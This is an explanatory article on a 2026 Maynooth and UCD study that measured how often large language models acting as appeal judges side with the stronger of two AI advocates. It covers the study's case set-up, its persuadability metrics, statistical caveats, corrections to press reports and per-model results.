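# The Maynooth and UCD study of how easily AI judges are persuaded

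## What the study asked and where it came from

In June 2026, Oisin Suttle, who teaches law at Maynooth University, and David Lillis, a computer scientist at University College Dublin (UCD), reported that AI systems asked to decide difficult legal appeals tend to side with whichever party has the better advocate. They tested 20 AI judge set-ups and found the effect in every one. The stronger advocate typically won between 58% and 71% of the time, depending on the judge, according to Suttle's *Judge Dread?* (2026), an article in the Law Society of Ireland's magazine.

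Suttle is interested in what a legal system may fairly expect of a decision-maker, and Lillis had earlier co-written a survey of software that finds arguments in legal texts. They took up the question now because courts, tribunals and public agencies in several countries have begun to try out AI for research, sorting cases and drafting judgments.

### Models as judges and as advocates

The systems in the study are large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A large language model ("model" from here on) is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, often hundreds of billions of them. Its developers set those numbers by training it on enormous amounts of text, first to predict how a passage continues and then to follow instructions. A user types a request, called a prompt, and the model writes a reply. Suttle points out that even the designers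 have only a vague sense of how a model reaches a particular conclusion. Anyone who wants to know how easily arguments sway a model therefore has to give it different arguments and compare its answers.

In this study, a judge model is a model asked to read a case and the arguments and name the party that should win. A general-purpose model needs only a prompt to act as a judge. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026), the fullest account of the work, includes the prompt used in the study. It contains the facts, the legal question and one argument from each side, followed by instructions to think step by step about how a US, English or Irish court should decide and to end with a line containing only the winner's name.

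An advocate model is asked to write the strongest argument for one party. Its prompt contains the facts, the legal question and the name of the party to argue for. The model's stated goal is to convince a court, and its argument must be honest, faithful to the scenario and at most 300 words long. Four models served as advocates, and three of them (GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro) also served as judges, so a judge model sometimes read its own arguments.

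The judge model is prompted to decide which party should prevail on the facts and the law. The arguments are supposed to help it reach an answer about the case, whereas the judge of a debating contest decides who argued better, so it would be no problem there if the better speaker kept winning. Advocates were assigned to sides at random, so if a judge model sides with one advocate over another across many trials, the merits of the cases cannot be the explanation.

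### Hearing both sides and still deciding alone

The study draws on an old legal principle, *audi alteram partem* (Latin for "hear the other side"), which obliges a court or an official to listen to the people a decision will affect before making it. Suttle and Lillis cite the legal scholar Peter Cane on what this duty involves in administrative law, which governs decisions by public authorities. It includes the right to present a case orally or in writing, to question the opponent's witnesses, to have a representative, and to receive reasons that deal with the parties' arguments. Lawyers today mostly defend the principle as fairness to each party, but its classical roots also include the more practical argument that someone who has heard everybody is more likely to get the answer right.

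On either view, a hearing is worth little if the decision-maker has already privately decided. A decision-maker with a duty to listen therefore also has a duty to be open to persuasion by either side.

Suttle and Lillis weigh this against a second demand. A legal system appoints particular people as judges because it expects them to decide well, and it expects the decisions to be their own. The legal philosopher Amalia Amaya, whose *Reasoning in Character* (2025) they draw on, calls this quality "intellectual autonomy". Amaya's good judge will change position in response to other people's arguments, but avoids both "floppiness and fleetingness" and "rigidity and stubbornness". A stubborn judge makes the hearing pointless, while a floppy one, who agrees with whoever spoke last or best, in effect lets the lawyers decide, which gives an advantage to whichever party can afford the better lawyer.

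Amaya describes a trait of character but does not quantify it. Suttle and Lillis accept this. They do not claim that any level of persuadability is the correct one, and they call the question of how much is too much a political one. They set out to measure persuadability so that whoever has to choose a model for such work can know how it behaves.

The two demands conflict most in hard cases. An easy question has one right answer, which a competent judge should reach whatever the advocates do. If an argument does sway the judge, an observer can check whether it moved them towards that answer or away from it. Suttle and Lillis call a question hard if competent legal experts are likely to disagree on it. Either answer may be legally defensible, which is why the legal system leaves the question to someone's judgment. Advocates have the most room to influence the result in these cases, and there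 is no agreed answer to check it against. Suttle and Lillis therefore took their cases from split decisions, which are appeal court rulings with at least one dissenting judge. In each, experienced judges who were trying to get the law right had reached opposite conclusions.

Without right answers, Suttle and Lillis could not count a model's mistakes, only see whether its decisions changed with the advocate. They also sought out cases where persuasion matters most, so the win rates can't be assumed to hold for routine disputes without a new test. Suttle makes this point too, and adds that other areas of law, other jurisdictions or differently worded prompts might give different results.

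### What earlier research had left out

Researchers had tested models on legal work for some years before this study. Much of that research measured how accurately models answer legal questions, interpret statutes, or predict court rulings. Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, used a simulated appeal to test whether GPT-4o follows precedent and whether sympathy for the defendant sways it. Andrew Blair-Stanek and Benjamin Van Durme examined consistency, and found that the same model, given the same facts and law, would often reach different conclusions. Suttle and Lillis took three things from Blair-Stanek and Van Durme: the use of split decisions to identify hard cases, the method for summarising cases, and the American summaries themselves.

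There was a separate literature on persuasion, which grew largely out of worry about misinformation. Most of it measured how well models persuade people about politics, public health or matters of fact. Suttle and Lillis took some predictions to test from a smaller body of work, which measured how easily models are persuaded. In 2025 work that they cite, Haodong Zhao and colleagues found that larger models, and models built to reason before they answer, are harder to persuade. Their results also suggested that models are easier to persuade on subjective questions than on objective ones.

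None of the persuasion research that Suttle and Lillis reviewed dealt with legal questions, which fall between fact and opinion. The law sometimes supplies an objectively right answer and often does not, but even then a court can accept an argument only if it satisfies explicit legal criteria. The usual experiment also differed from a courtroom because it had one persuader and one listener. Researchers could measure persuasion by asking for the listener's view before and after the argument and checking whether it had changed. A court has two opposing persuaders and a third party who ideally starts with no view, so there is no change of view to measure. Suttle instead describes persuadability in this setting as a tendency to agree with some arguments or advocates independently of the merits.

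The nearest precedent Suttle and Lillis name is AgentsCourt, a system that Zhitao He and colleagues published in 2024. It simulates a debate between the parties to support a judge's decision, but its developers did not examine what difference the quality of the arguments made. Suttle and Lillis therefore call their work the first systematic exploration of how persuadable models are in legal settings. Their claim is fairly narrow, since it covers legal questions argued by competing advocates who were chosen to differ in skill.

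### The versions of the paper

The study exists in several versions, and most of the evidence on *why* the models are swayed is only in the last. Suttle and Lillis posted a preprint (a paper made public before formal publication), *Persuadability and LLMs as Legal Decision Tools*, in April 2026. They presented it in Singapore on the opening day of the International Conference on Artificial Intelligence and Law, the field's main scientific meeting. The Irish Times' *AI ‘judges’ can be ‘very persuadable’, study finds* points to Monday 8 June as the date. The conference ran until 12 June and was held in Asia for the first time, according to its host (SMU Centre for Digital Law, *21st International Conference on Artificial Intelligence and Law (ICAIL 2026)*, 2026). A revised version of the paper followed on 19 June.

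A much longer manuscript followed later in the summer with a new title, *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models as Legal Decision Tools*. Its reference list gives 5 July 2026 as the access date for one source, so the authors finished it after that date.

The short conference paper reports the main experiment, with results for all 20 judge set-ups, and some first attempts to separate the effect of an argument's legal content from the effect of its style. In those attempts, the authors gave only some advocate models a summary of the arguments from the real case, and they compared results across the three jurisdictions.

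The expanded manuscript keeps this material and adds a good deal:

- a breakdown of the results case by case
- trials in which the authors reversed the order of the parties and their arguments
- trials in which a judge model read a single argument, against the conclusion it had reached by itself
- a comparison with the opinions of two law graduates on which arguments were stronger
- an analysis of how many arguments each advocate made, and of what type

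Some of the smaller models seemed surprisingly hard to persuade, and in the conference paper Suttle and Lillis conjectured that these models could not tell a strong argument from a weak one. Newspapers reported this point in June, and The Irish Times kept it tentative, writing that the models "may simply struggle" with competing arguments. Only the expanded manuscript includes the single-argument trials, which tested the conjecture more directly.

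### Where the press misdescribed the test

The Irish Times accurately described the experiment, in which one AI argued each side, a third acted as judge, and the researchers varied which model did the arguing. However, it described the study as "published on Monday", when the preprint had been public since April. PILA's *Irish Study Finds AI Legal Decision-Makers Can Be “Talked Into” Verdicts* (2026), a summary of 17 June from an Irish public-interest law network, also accurately reports who did what.

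Legal Futures' *Groundbreaking test finds AI judges "too persuadable"*, a report on a news site for lawyers in England and Wales, is less reliable. It describes an AI prosecutor facing an AI defence over "genuine evidence" from court cases, but the two sides in the prompts are named parties to an appeal, not a prosecutor and a defence. The models also saw no witness statements, documents or exhibits. They read a short summary of each appeal, with three paragraphs of facts, which an older OpenAI model called o1 had written from the judges' published opinions. A trial court has to work out from evidence what happened, whereas these models were given the facts and had to decide a point of law. The results therefore cannot show whether a clever advocate could persuade a model to disbelieve an honest witness.

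Legal Futures also wrote that the researchers varied "how much one side argued their case", but they gave every advocate the same word limit and varied the model that wrote the argument. The site's count of "20 systems" is also imprecise, because the 20 set-ups form ten pairs, and most pairs use the same model twice, with more or less room to reason before it answers. The site raised a concern that AI judges might mislead juries, but the experiment had no jury.

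Legal Futures also wrongly printed, as a conclusion of the paper, a sentence saying that AI systems in the justice field are "open to manipulation". Neither the revised conference paper nor the expanded manuscript contains that sentence. The word "manipulation" suggests trickery, which Suttle and Lillis did not test. They had told every advocate model to be honest and to keep to the facts.

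## How the cases, arguments and judges were set up

Suttle and Lillis ran 24,000 trials on only 15 split decisions, five each from the US Courts of Appeals, the Court of Appeal of England and Wales, and the Supreme Court of Ireland.

A dispute from Colorado can illustrate each step in a trial. It comes from the same collection as the five American cases, but may not be one of them.

### From a judgment to a one-page problem

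Lanphere & Urbaniak was a law firm in Colorado Springs that defended people charged with traffic offences and drunk driving. It found clients by writing to people whose names and addresses it took from criminal justice records. In 1992 Colorado began requiring anyone who wanted those records to sign a promise not to use them to solicit business. The firm's partners and the director of a drug and alcohol treatment centre refused to sign and sued the state for violating their right to free speech. The Reporters Committee, an American press-freedom group, reported in its notice *Law limiting access to crime records upheld* (1994) that they sued in June and lost in the district court in November.

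The federal appeals court in Denver also decided for the state in April 1994, with one judge dissenting. The majority opinion in *Lanphere & Urbaniak v. Colorado*, by Tacha (1994), did not fully accept either side's view. Colorado had argued that the dispute was only about access to records, not speech. The court agreed that nobody has a constitutional right to see such records, but it held that Colorado was restricting speech by releasing them to some people and refusing others because of what they wanted to say.

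It therefore applied the four-part test for limits on commercial speech that the Supreme Court set out in *Central Hudson* (1980). The speech must concern something lawful and not be misleading, the government's interest must be substantial, the restriction must directly advance that interest, and it must go no further than necessary. The court had the most trouble with the last part, but decided that Colorado's law was a "reasonable fit", partly because the state had not banned the letters themselves.

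The case later became one of 500 legal problems that Blair-Stanek and Van Durme published for testing models in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025). All 500 come from the federal Courts of Appeals, which sit one level below the US Supreme Court and usually hear cases in panels of three judges. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme kept only cases in which one judge dissented. They dropped judgments under 10,000 characters, which are often decided on simple procedural points, and those over 50,000, which are hard to summarise briefly. They also left out lawsuits that federal courts decide under state law, because laws differ between states.

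They then had OpenAI's o1 rewrite each judgment as three paragraphs of facts and two of argument, one for each side. They instructed it to give both sides' best arguments equal strength and not to hint at who had won. The finished problems average 665 words, including a closing question asking which party should prevail.

The researchers also instructed o1 to change the names of people and organisations, but not those of states, countries or government agencies. American federal judgments are free of copyright and easy to find online, so the models had almost certainly seen the originals in training. In the Colorado problem, Lanphere & Urbaniak became Green & Brown, a firm in the invented town of Redwood Falls, and the treatment centre became the Harbor Steps Recovery Program.

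This disguise is fairly thin, because the summary still refers to Colorado, describes the disputed law and cites real precedents by name. A judge model that had learned the judgment in training could plausibly recognise the case. It might then give the same answer whoever argued it, which would make it look harder to persuade than it would be on a new dispute.

The summary also leaves out *Central Hudson*, the precedent for the court's test. An advocate model or the judge model would have to supply it from its training.

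Suttle and Lillis used the same method for the English and Irish cases. Their prompts also separate the central legal question from the facts, unlike the original five-paragraph format. For the Colorado case, the question might be whether a state may refuse to give people records because they want to use them for advertising.

### Writing the arguments

Suttle and Lillis needed advocates of unequal skill to test whether judge models prefer better advocacy. They chose GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 from OpenAI, Gemini 3 Pro from Google and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from Anthropic. GPT-4o, the oldest of the four, turned out to be the weakest advocate, and GPT-5.1 the strongest.

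The advocates' prompt set a 300-word limit. It did not name the country, so an advocate model had to work out from the facts which law applied, and it did not include the opponent's argument.

The advocates wrote under two conditions. In the first, they saw only the facts and the legal question. In the second, they also saw a summary of the main arguments both sides had made in the real case. An advocate for Green & Brown would find in the summary *Shapero v. Kentucky Bar Association*, the 1988 decision in which the Supreme Court struck down a ban on lawyers' letters to people known to need legal help. Without the summary, the advocate would have to come up with that case unaided.

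This comparison was meant to separate legal content from style, and it gave some sign that content matters. But the two conditions may differ less than they seem to. In the Colorado problem, an advocate who saw only the "facts" would still have the outline of both sides' arguments, because the third paragraph reports that some people relied on the American tradition of open criminal proceedings, while others stressed the privacy of people who had only been accused. If the other summaries are similar, the experiment would tend to understate how much the original arguments help.

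A model can respond differently to the same prompt, so each advocate wrote five arguments for each side of each case. That makes 600 arguments in each condition (15 cases × 2 sides × 4 advocates × 5 arguments) and 1,200 in all. The judge models read these arguments, not the summaries of what the real lawyers had said.

### The 20 judges

Suttle and Lillis used judge models that differed in size, in how much they could reason before answering, and in whether they were open-weight, meaning that users can download them and run them on their own machines. Suttle explains that courts and public agencies may need open-weight models because they don't want to send the private information they handle to an outside company.

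The reasoning setting controls how much a model works through a problem before answering. Some developers let users set a limit in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Others offer named levels, an on/off switch or two separate models.

| Group | Judge model | More reasoning | Less reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, closed | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8,000 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
| Large, closed | Gemini 3 Pro | 8,000 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
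| Large, closed | GPT-5.1 | medium | low |
| Large, open-weight | DeepSeek | "reasoner" version | "chat" version |
| Large, open-weight | Qwen3-32B | on | off |
| Small, closed | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8,000 tokens | off |
| Small, closed | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | on | off |
| Small, closed | GPT-5 nano | medium | minimal |
| Small, open-weight | Mistral | Magistral Small | Mistral Small 3.2 |
| Small, open-weight | Qwen3-8B | on | off |

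These categories are rough. Qwen3-32B counts as large with 32 billion adjustable numbers, while Mistral Small 3.2 counts as small with 24 billion. The developers of the closed models do not publish their sizes, so "small" for them means the cheaper, lighter model in a company's range. "Less reasoning" also varies in meaning. The three large closed models still reason at their lower setting, but Claude Haiku's reasoning is switched off. The prompt told every judge model to think step by step, so even those with reasoning switched off were supposed to write out some analysis before naming a winner.

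### Running a trial

For each trial, the researchers filled in the judge prompt with a case and one argument for each side. They introduced the arguments with "One side argues as follows" and "The other side argues as follows", and did not tell the judge model that models had written them. They supplied no statutes or precedents beyond those in the summary and the arguments, and told the judge model to rely on the facts given and its own "knowledge of the law".

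The judge model had to pick one of the two parties, even if it judged the case to be evenly balanced. Limiting it to two choices made the results easy to count, but real appeal courts can also allow an appeal in part or send a case back to a lower court with instructions.

In the Colorado case, GPT-5.1 might argue for the state and GPT-4o for Green & Brown in one trial, and the other way round in another. The party that had won the real case, here Colorado, always came first in the prompt. If a judge model favoured the first party, that would help whichever advocate was arguing for it, but assigning advocates to sides at random spreads that advantage among the four advocates.

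Each of the 20 set-ups decided 600 trials in each of the two conditions, for a total of 24,000. The four advocates form six possible pairs, so in each condition, each pair appeared in about 100 of a set-up's trials and each case in about 40. Each of the 1,200 arguments appeared in an average of 40 trials across the whole study.

The researchers discarded 35 trials, about one in 700, which is too few to change the overall results much. The rates reported for the larger judge models are all consistent with a full 600 trials, so the discarded ones seem to have come from the smaller models, perhaps because some replies did not end with a usable name.

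Suttle and Lillis have put their code and data online, but the closed models make the experiment hard to repeat exactly. Google had withdrawn Gemini 3 Pro before the researchers ran their follow-up trials, so they had to use Gemini 3.1 Pro instead. The open-weight models should be easier to test again, since anyone who keeps a copy can still run it.

### What the judge models did not get

A judge in a real appeal has the documents and evidence from the lower court, along with full written arguments from both sides. The judge models had a summary of a few hundred words. In the Colorado case, the firm argued that the state had invented its concern for privacy to win the lawsuit, and quoted a state senator's speech introducing the law. Tacha found that the speech briefly described what the law did, and concluded that it was consistent with protecting privacy. The summary does not mention the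 speech, so a judge model could not have checked either side's reading of it.

Summaries can also unintentionally favour one side. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme compared three models on their 500 problems and found that any two agreed with each other 70% to 79% of the time, but each agreed with the real court only 46% to 54% of the time. They suggest that a five-paragraph summary may push a problem towards one side, whereas the court had the full case before it. The models' similar training could also explain their agreement. A slanted summary would not favour any advocate in the Maynooth and UCD experiment, because all four argued both sides. But it could make a case easier to decide than it was for the original judges, leaving less room for persuasion.

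The advocates also had no chance to answer each other. In the real dispute, the firm said that privacy was a weak excuse because local newspapers might publish the same names. The court replied that the firm would hardly have sued if the names were so easy to find. A judge model can generate a similar objection in its reasoning, but the advocate can't respond to it. Oral questioning might help a weaker advocate repair a poor argument, or it might expose one that only sounded good. It is unclear which effect would be larger, so the lack of an exchange could have made the judge models look either more or less persuadable than they would be in a fuller hearing.

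The experiment also did not check the advocates' citations against the sources. Models sometimes invent precedents, and Suttle mentions a database that lists 1,598 cases of AI-drafted submissions with made-up sources. The prompt told the advocates to be honest, but that did not guarantee their citations were accurate. In a courtroom, the opposing lawyer or the judge can look up a suspicious case. The judge model had only its training to go on, and might accept a false citation that a court would have caught. Some of the arguments that look like good advocacy could therefore rest on errors.

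The researchers deliberately chose only hard cases, which had divided experienced judges. They did not test easy cases, so we don't know whether a judge model would still get the right answer when the law clearly favours the weaker advocate. A model that sided with the better advocate even then would be much more worrying than one that did so only in hard cases.

Finally, no human lawyers took part. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that conversational AI was more persuasive than skilled people with strong incentives to succeed, so models are not necessarily weaker persuaders than people. But a conversation is quite different from a 300-word submission to a judge model. The gap between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 may also be wider or narrower than the gap between an experienced barrister and a person without a lawyer. The study can show that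 judge models respond to differences between these four advocates, but it can't measure the advantage of hiring a better human lawyer.

### Why 15 cases is a small base

The study is smaller than its 24,000 trials suggest, because they all use the same 15 disputes. Repeating the trials reduces uncertainty about how the judges respond to those disputes, but not about how they would respond to others.

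With 600 trials, chance in individual decisions would typically move a win rate near 50% by about two percentage points (the standard error is √(0.25/600), or 0.02). More trials would reduce that error. But the advantage of having a better advocate probably also varies by case. It might be large in a dispute about free speech and small in one about the wording of a tax statute, and only more cases can average out those differences.

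Suppose the stronger advocate's win rate had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points across cases. An average over 15 cases would then have a standard error of 15/√15, or nearly four points, however many times the researchers repeated each case. For the five cases from a single country, it would be almost seven points.

Suttle and Lillis's significance tests count individual trials. The tests are good evidence that the judge models responded to the advocates in these 15 cases. The effect appeared in every set-up, so it is unlikely to be a fluke of one model. The tests are weaker evidence of how large the effect would be in another 15 hard cases.

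Comparisons between countries need even more caution. Five cases can't represent a country's law, and the Irish Supreme Court is its country's highest court, while the American and English courts are each below a supreme court. A difference between the Irish and American results might come from how much the models learned in training about each country's law, from the type of dispute that reaches each court, or just from which five cases the researchers picked.

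More American cases would be easy to add. Suttle and Lillis used five of the 500 problems that Blair-Stanek and Van Durme had already prepared, and about 13,000 decisions since 1950 meet the same criteria.

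## How persuadability is measured

Participants in most experiments on persuasion give their opinion twice. In *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models* (2024), people rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7, read an argument, and rated their support again. Anthropic used the size of the change to measure how persuasive the argument was.

In *Reasoning or Rambling?*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) applied the same approach to models. They asked a model a question, sent it one message arguing for a different answer, and asked again. Their "persuasion rate" is the share of questions on which the model switched to the answer in the message. For factual questions, they used only those the model had first answered correctly, so every switch was a mistake.

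### Why a court needs a different test

Suttle points out that a court has no starting opinion to compare with. A researcher could create one by asking a judge model to decide on the bare facts, then show it both arguments and see whether its decision changes, though this comparison would miss a lot.

A before-and-after test can miss how persuadable a model is. Suppose a judge model decides for Colorado in the dispute over criminal records, then reads an excellent argument for Colorado and a feeble one for the law firm, and decides for Colorado again. The test would record no persuasion, even if an excellent argument for the firm would have changed the model's decision. The test could also record persuasion when the arguments had no effect, because models sometimes change their answers to hard legal questions when asked again.

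The two kinds of test also require different abilities. Suttle and Lillis note that a model can go along with a single argument without being able to judge how good it is, but to side with the stronger of two competing arguments, it has to tell which one is stronger. They therefore dropped the starting opinion and counted how often each judge model sided with each advocate.

### How random assignment removes the merits

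A simple count of wins would be misleading if one advocate kept getting the easier side. Random assignment deals with this.

Suppose a judge model decides for Colorado in 80% of trials, regardless of which model argues each side. GPT-5.1 represents Colorado in about half of its trials against GPT-4o and wins 80% of those. It represents the firm in the other half and wins 20%. Both models therefore win about 50% of their trials overall, so the judge model's preference for Colorado cancels out.

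Now suppose Colorado wins 90% of the time when GPT-5.1 represents it, but only 60% when GPT-4o does. GPT-5.1 then wins 90% of its trials for Colorado and 40% of its trials for the firm, or 65% overall. The judge model still favours Colorado, but the 15 points above 50% come from the advocates.

The cancellation is exact only on average. In 100 trials, one advocate could easily represent the favoured party 55 times and the other 45 times. Suttle and Lillis could have removed this imbalance by having both advocates in each pair argue each side of every case equally often.

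### The two formulas

Pairwise persuadability, or p2, measures how far a judge model favours one of two advocates:

p2 = |m1 − m2| / (2n)

Here m1 and m2 are the numbers of trials won by the first and second advocates, and n is the total number of trials. The vertical bars mean that only the size of the difference counts, not which advocate was ahead. Every trial has a winner, so m1 and m2 add up to n, and p2 is the distance between either advocate's win rate and 50%. GPT-5.1's 65% in the example gives a p2 of 0.15. Scores range from 0, when the advocates win equally often, to 0.5, when one of them wins every trial.

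Population persuadability, or p_pop, is the average p2 over all six pairs of advocates. The published scores fit an average in which every trial counts equally, so pairs that met more often have more weight:

p_pop = Σ|m1 − m2| / (2N)

Σ denotes the sum of the differences for the six pairs, and N is the total number of trials, normally 600. Adding p_pop to 50% gives the average win rate of whichever advocate did better in each pair. Suttle gives a range of 58% to 71% for the stronger advocate, which corresponds to p_pop scores from 0.08 to about 0.21.

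"Stronger" here means only that the judge model sided with that advocate more often. The scores also depend on which advocates took part. If all four had been equally good, even a very impressionable judge model would have scored low. Scores are comparable between judge models that read arguments from the same four advocates, but not with scores from a study that used other advocates.

### What the scores mean for a party

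Two of the published p2 scores are 0.2328 and 0.4052. Suttle and Lillis do not report the number of trials behind each score, but both are consistent with 116 trials, and no other total between 80 and 130 gives 0.2328. With 116 trials, the first score would mean 85 wins to 31, and the second 105 to 11. The total is above the average of 100 per pair because the random draw did not use every pair equally often. Other scores fit slightly different totals.

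A party would probably care less about an advocate's win rate than about how much its own chances depend on which advocate it has. Let a be the party's chance of winning with the first advocate, against the second, and b its chance if the two advocates change places. The first advocate represents the party half the time, winning with probability a, and opposes it the other half, winning with probability 1 − b. The first advocate's overall win rate is therefore:

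½a + ½(1 − b) = ½ + ½(a − b)

The distance from 50% is half the difference between a and b, so swapping the advocates changes the party's average chance of winning by 2 × p2.

| p2 | Wins in 116 trials | Stronger advocate's win rate | Change in a party's chance if the advocates swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58 to 58 | 50% | 0 points |
| 0.2328 | 85 to 31 | 73% | 47 points |
| 0.4052 | 105 to 11 | 91% | 81 points |
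| 0.5 | 116 to 0 | 100% | 100 points |

With a p2 of 0.2328, a party wins on average 73% of the time with the stronger advocate and 27% with the weaker one. If the stronger advocate wins 58% to 71% of the time, swapping the advocates still changes a party's chances by 16 to 42 percentage points.

These are averages over 15 cases. A change of 47 points could come from a similar effect in every case, or from a few cases that depend entirely on the advocate and others in which the advocate makes no difference.

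Effects in opposite directions can also cancel out. If GPT-5.1 wrote the better arguments in half the cases and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the other half, each might win 50% of the trials between them. Their p2 would then be close to zero, even though the judge model had followed the better argument every time. The score measures how consistently a judge model favours one advocate over another, so it may understate the model's overall sensitivity to arguments.

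### Why even a coin toss scores above zero

A judge that ignored the advocates would still almost always score above zero, because one advocate would win a few more trials by luck. The formula counts any lead as persuadability, whichever advocate has it.

Suttle and Lillis do not give a figure for this floor, but it follows from their formula. If a judge tossed a coin in each of n trials, an advocate's win rate would vary around 50% with a standard deviation of 1/(2√n). On a bell curve, the average distance from the mean is √(2/π), or about 0.8, standard deviations. Multiplying the two gives an average p2 of 1/√(2πn). For 100 trials this is 0.04, so the coin-tossing judge would appear to side with the "stronger" advocate 54% of the time on average.

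A judge with fixed views would score about the same. If it always decided for Colorado, the advocate who happened to represent Colorado more often would win more cases.

Suttle and Lillis also report each judge model's highest p2 among the six pairs. The floor for this figure is about 0.08, because the highest of six scores tends to be the one that luck has raised the most. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing test results, applies a standard correction that requires stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows, and it applies this to every comparison, not just those a researcher might want to report. With 116 trials, a single pair needs a win rate of about 59% to pass the usual 5% significance test, but the highest of six needs about 62%. The lowest win rate Suttle gives for the strongest advocate against the weakest is 63%, which narrowly passes.

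The floor does not account for the main result. The lowest p_pop in the study is 0.08, and a judge that tossed coins would score above roughly 0.06 only about one time in 20. The floor also has almost no effect on a p2 as high as 0.23, because luck is very unlikely to reverse so large a lead.

With 100 trials, a true lead of three percentage points would appear on average as nearly five, which makes small differences between low-scoring judge models harder to interpret. Using half the trials to identify the stronger advocate and the other half to measure the lead would avoid this.

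### Trials that share cases and arguments

Suttle and Lillis mostly use chi-squared and binomial tests, which treat the trials as independent even though they reuse the same 15 cases. This can make results look much more precise than they are. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) recalculated the standard errors of Anthropic models' scores on three tests with groups of related questions. On DROP, which asks several questions about each passage, the standard error tripled from 0.44 to 1.34. On RACE-H, another reading test, it grew by only 10%, so the size of the problem depends on how similar results are within each group.

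A formula from survey research gives a rough idea of the problem here. *GYROval* (2026), a test of models' cultural values, quotes it as the "design effect", the factor by which grouping increases the variance of an average. With k trials per case it is:

1 + ρ(k − 1)

ρ (rho) measures how similar results within a case are, from 0 (no more similar than results from different cases) to 1 (identical). In the Maynooth and UCD study, k is 40 for each judge set-up in each condition. If we again assume that the stronger advocate's win rate has a standard deviation of 15 percentage points across cases, ρ would be about 0.09 and the design effect about 4.5. The 600 trials would then be worth only about 133 independent ones.

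Whether the tests need this correction depends on what they are meant to show. Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017) argue in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* that researchers should decide based on how they chose the groups and assigned the treatments, and that similarity within groups alone does not justify the correction. They simulated an experiment with 100 groups in which the treatment helped half the groups and harmed the rest. Correcting for the groups raised the standard error from 0.004 to 0.100, but the smaller figure was correct because the sample covered every group in the population and they randomized the treatment by individual.

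Suttle and Lillis also randomised the advocates for each trial, so claims about their 15 cases hardly need the correction, but claims about future cases do. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) similarly distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on similar questions in general. Two models can differ significantly on the fixed set without differing significantly in general.

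To correct for grouping, Miller recommends averaging the results for each question, or here each case, and then calculating the uncertainty from those averages. *evalci* repeatedly draws whole groups at random to see how much the overall result varies. But 15 cases are few for either method. *GYROval* cites a usual minimum of about 50 groups for the standard correction, and reports that with 11 to 20 groups, tests meant to give a false alarm 5% of the time do so 8% to 12% of the time. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) also warns that standard confidence intervals can fail for small, grouped tests.

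The trials share arguments as well as cases. If several of GPT-4o's five arguments for one party happened to be poor, they could lower its win rate with all 20 judge set-ups. New arguments from the same four advocates might give somewhat different results.

The judges may have worked through the same list of trials. The larger models' scores by country all fit 188 American, 222 English and 190 Irish trials, and separate random draws would almost never give the same three totals. If the list happened to give GPT-5.1 the easier side slightly too often, it would have helped GPT-5.1 with every judge model that agreed on which side was easier. The 20 results are therefore not 20 independent confirmations. A lucky draw would typically shift the win rate in a single pair by about five points, which is too little to explain a rate of 73% or 91% but could matter for the lowest scores.

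### Two ways to get a low score

A judge model can score low because it judges well, considering the advocates' arguments but making up its own mind, or because it can't weigh competing arguments. Suttle and Lillis suspected that some smaller models scored low for the second reason. A model that finds both arguments equally convincing may choose more or less at random, or keep choosing whichever party comes first in the prompt, so the stronger advocate has little advantage.

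In the Colorado case, a judge model that always decided for the state based on an interpretation of the law would score about 0.04, and so would one that picked a winner at random. Neither p2 nor p_pop distinguishes between them, because both formulas count wins by advocate and leave out which party won. For this reason, Suttle and Lillis needed the single-argument trials and also checked whether each judge model consistently preferred one party in a case.

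## How far the 20 AI judges were swayed

All 20 judge set-ups sided with the stronger advocate more often than chance would explain. Population persuadability (p_pop) ranged from 0.08 to 0.2008, so the stronger advocate won between 58% and 70% of the time on average. Suttle and Lillis give the upper figure as 71% in their text, and the press repeated it, but the highest score in their table corresponds to 70.1%.

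Most of the results were in the lower half of that range. Each set-up has two scores, one for each set of arguments. The median of the 40 scores is 0.125, or a win rate of 62.5%. At that rate, swapping the two advocates would change a party's chance of winning by 25 percentage points. Only six scores correspond to a win rate above 68%, all from DeepSeek, Qwen3-32B and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

The table gives the stronger advocate's win rate in per cent. The first figure in each cell is for advocates who saw only the facts and question, and the second is for those who also saw the summary.

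| Judge model | Average, more reasoning | Average, less reasoning | Most unequal pair, more reasoning | Most unequal pair, less reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60.3 / 60.7 | 62.8 / 61.7 | 73 / 75 | 79 / 78 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61.0 / 60.2 | 60.8 / 62.3 | 67 / 66 | 66 / 73 |
| GPT-5.1 | 60.8 / 59.5 | 62.2 / 61.3 | 72 / 68 | 73 / 71 |
| DeepSeek | 68.5 / 65.8 | 68.5 / 69.8 | 87 / 83 | 90 / 91 |
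| Qwen3-32B | 69.5 / 66.8 | 65.2 / 64.3 | 82 / 76 | 78 / 75 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 67.0 / 65.7 | 62.5 / 65.3 | 82 / 83 | 76 / 84 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 70.1 / 68.6 | 64.5 / 63.4 | 85 / 84 | 80 / 77 |
| GPT-5 nano | 63.5 / 63.5 | 58.9 / 58.0 | 72 / 72 | 63 / 67 |
| Mistral | 60.9 / 60.0 | 61.7 / 59.9 | 72 / 68 | 72 / 73 |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.8 / 62.5 | 62.4 / 63.3 | 71 / 72 | 71 / 78 |

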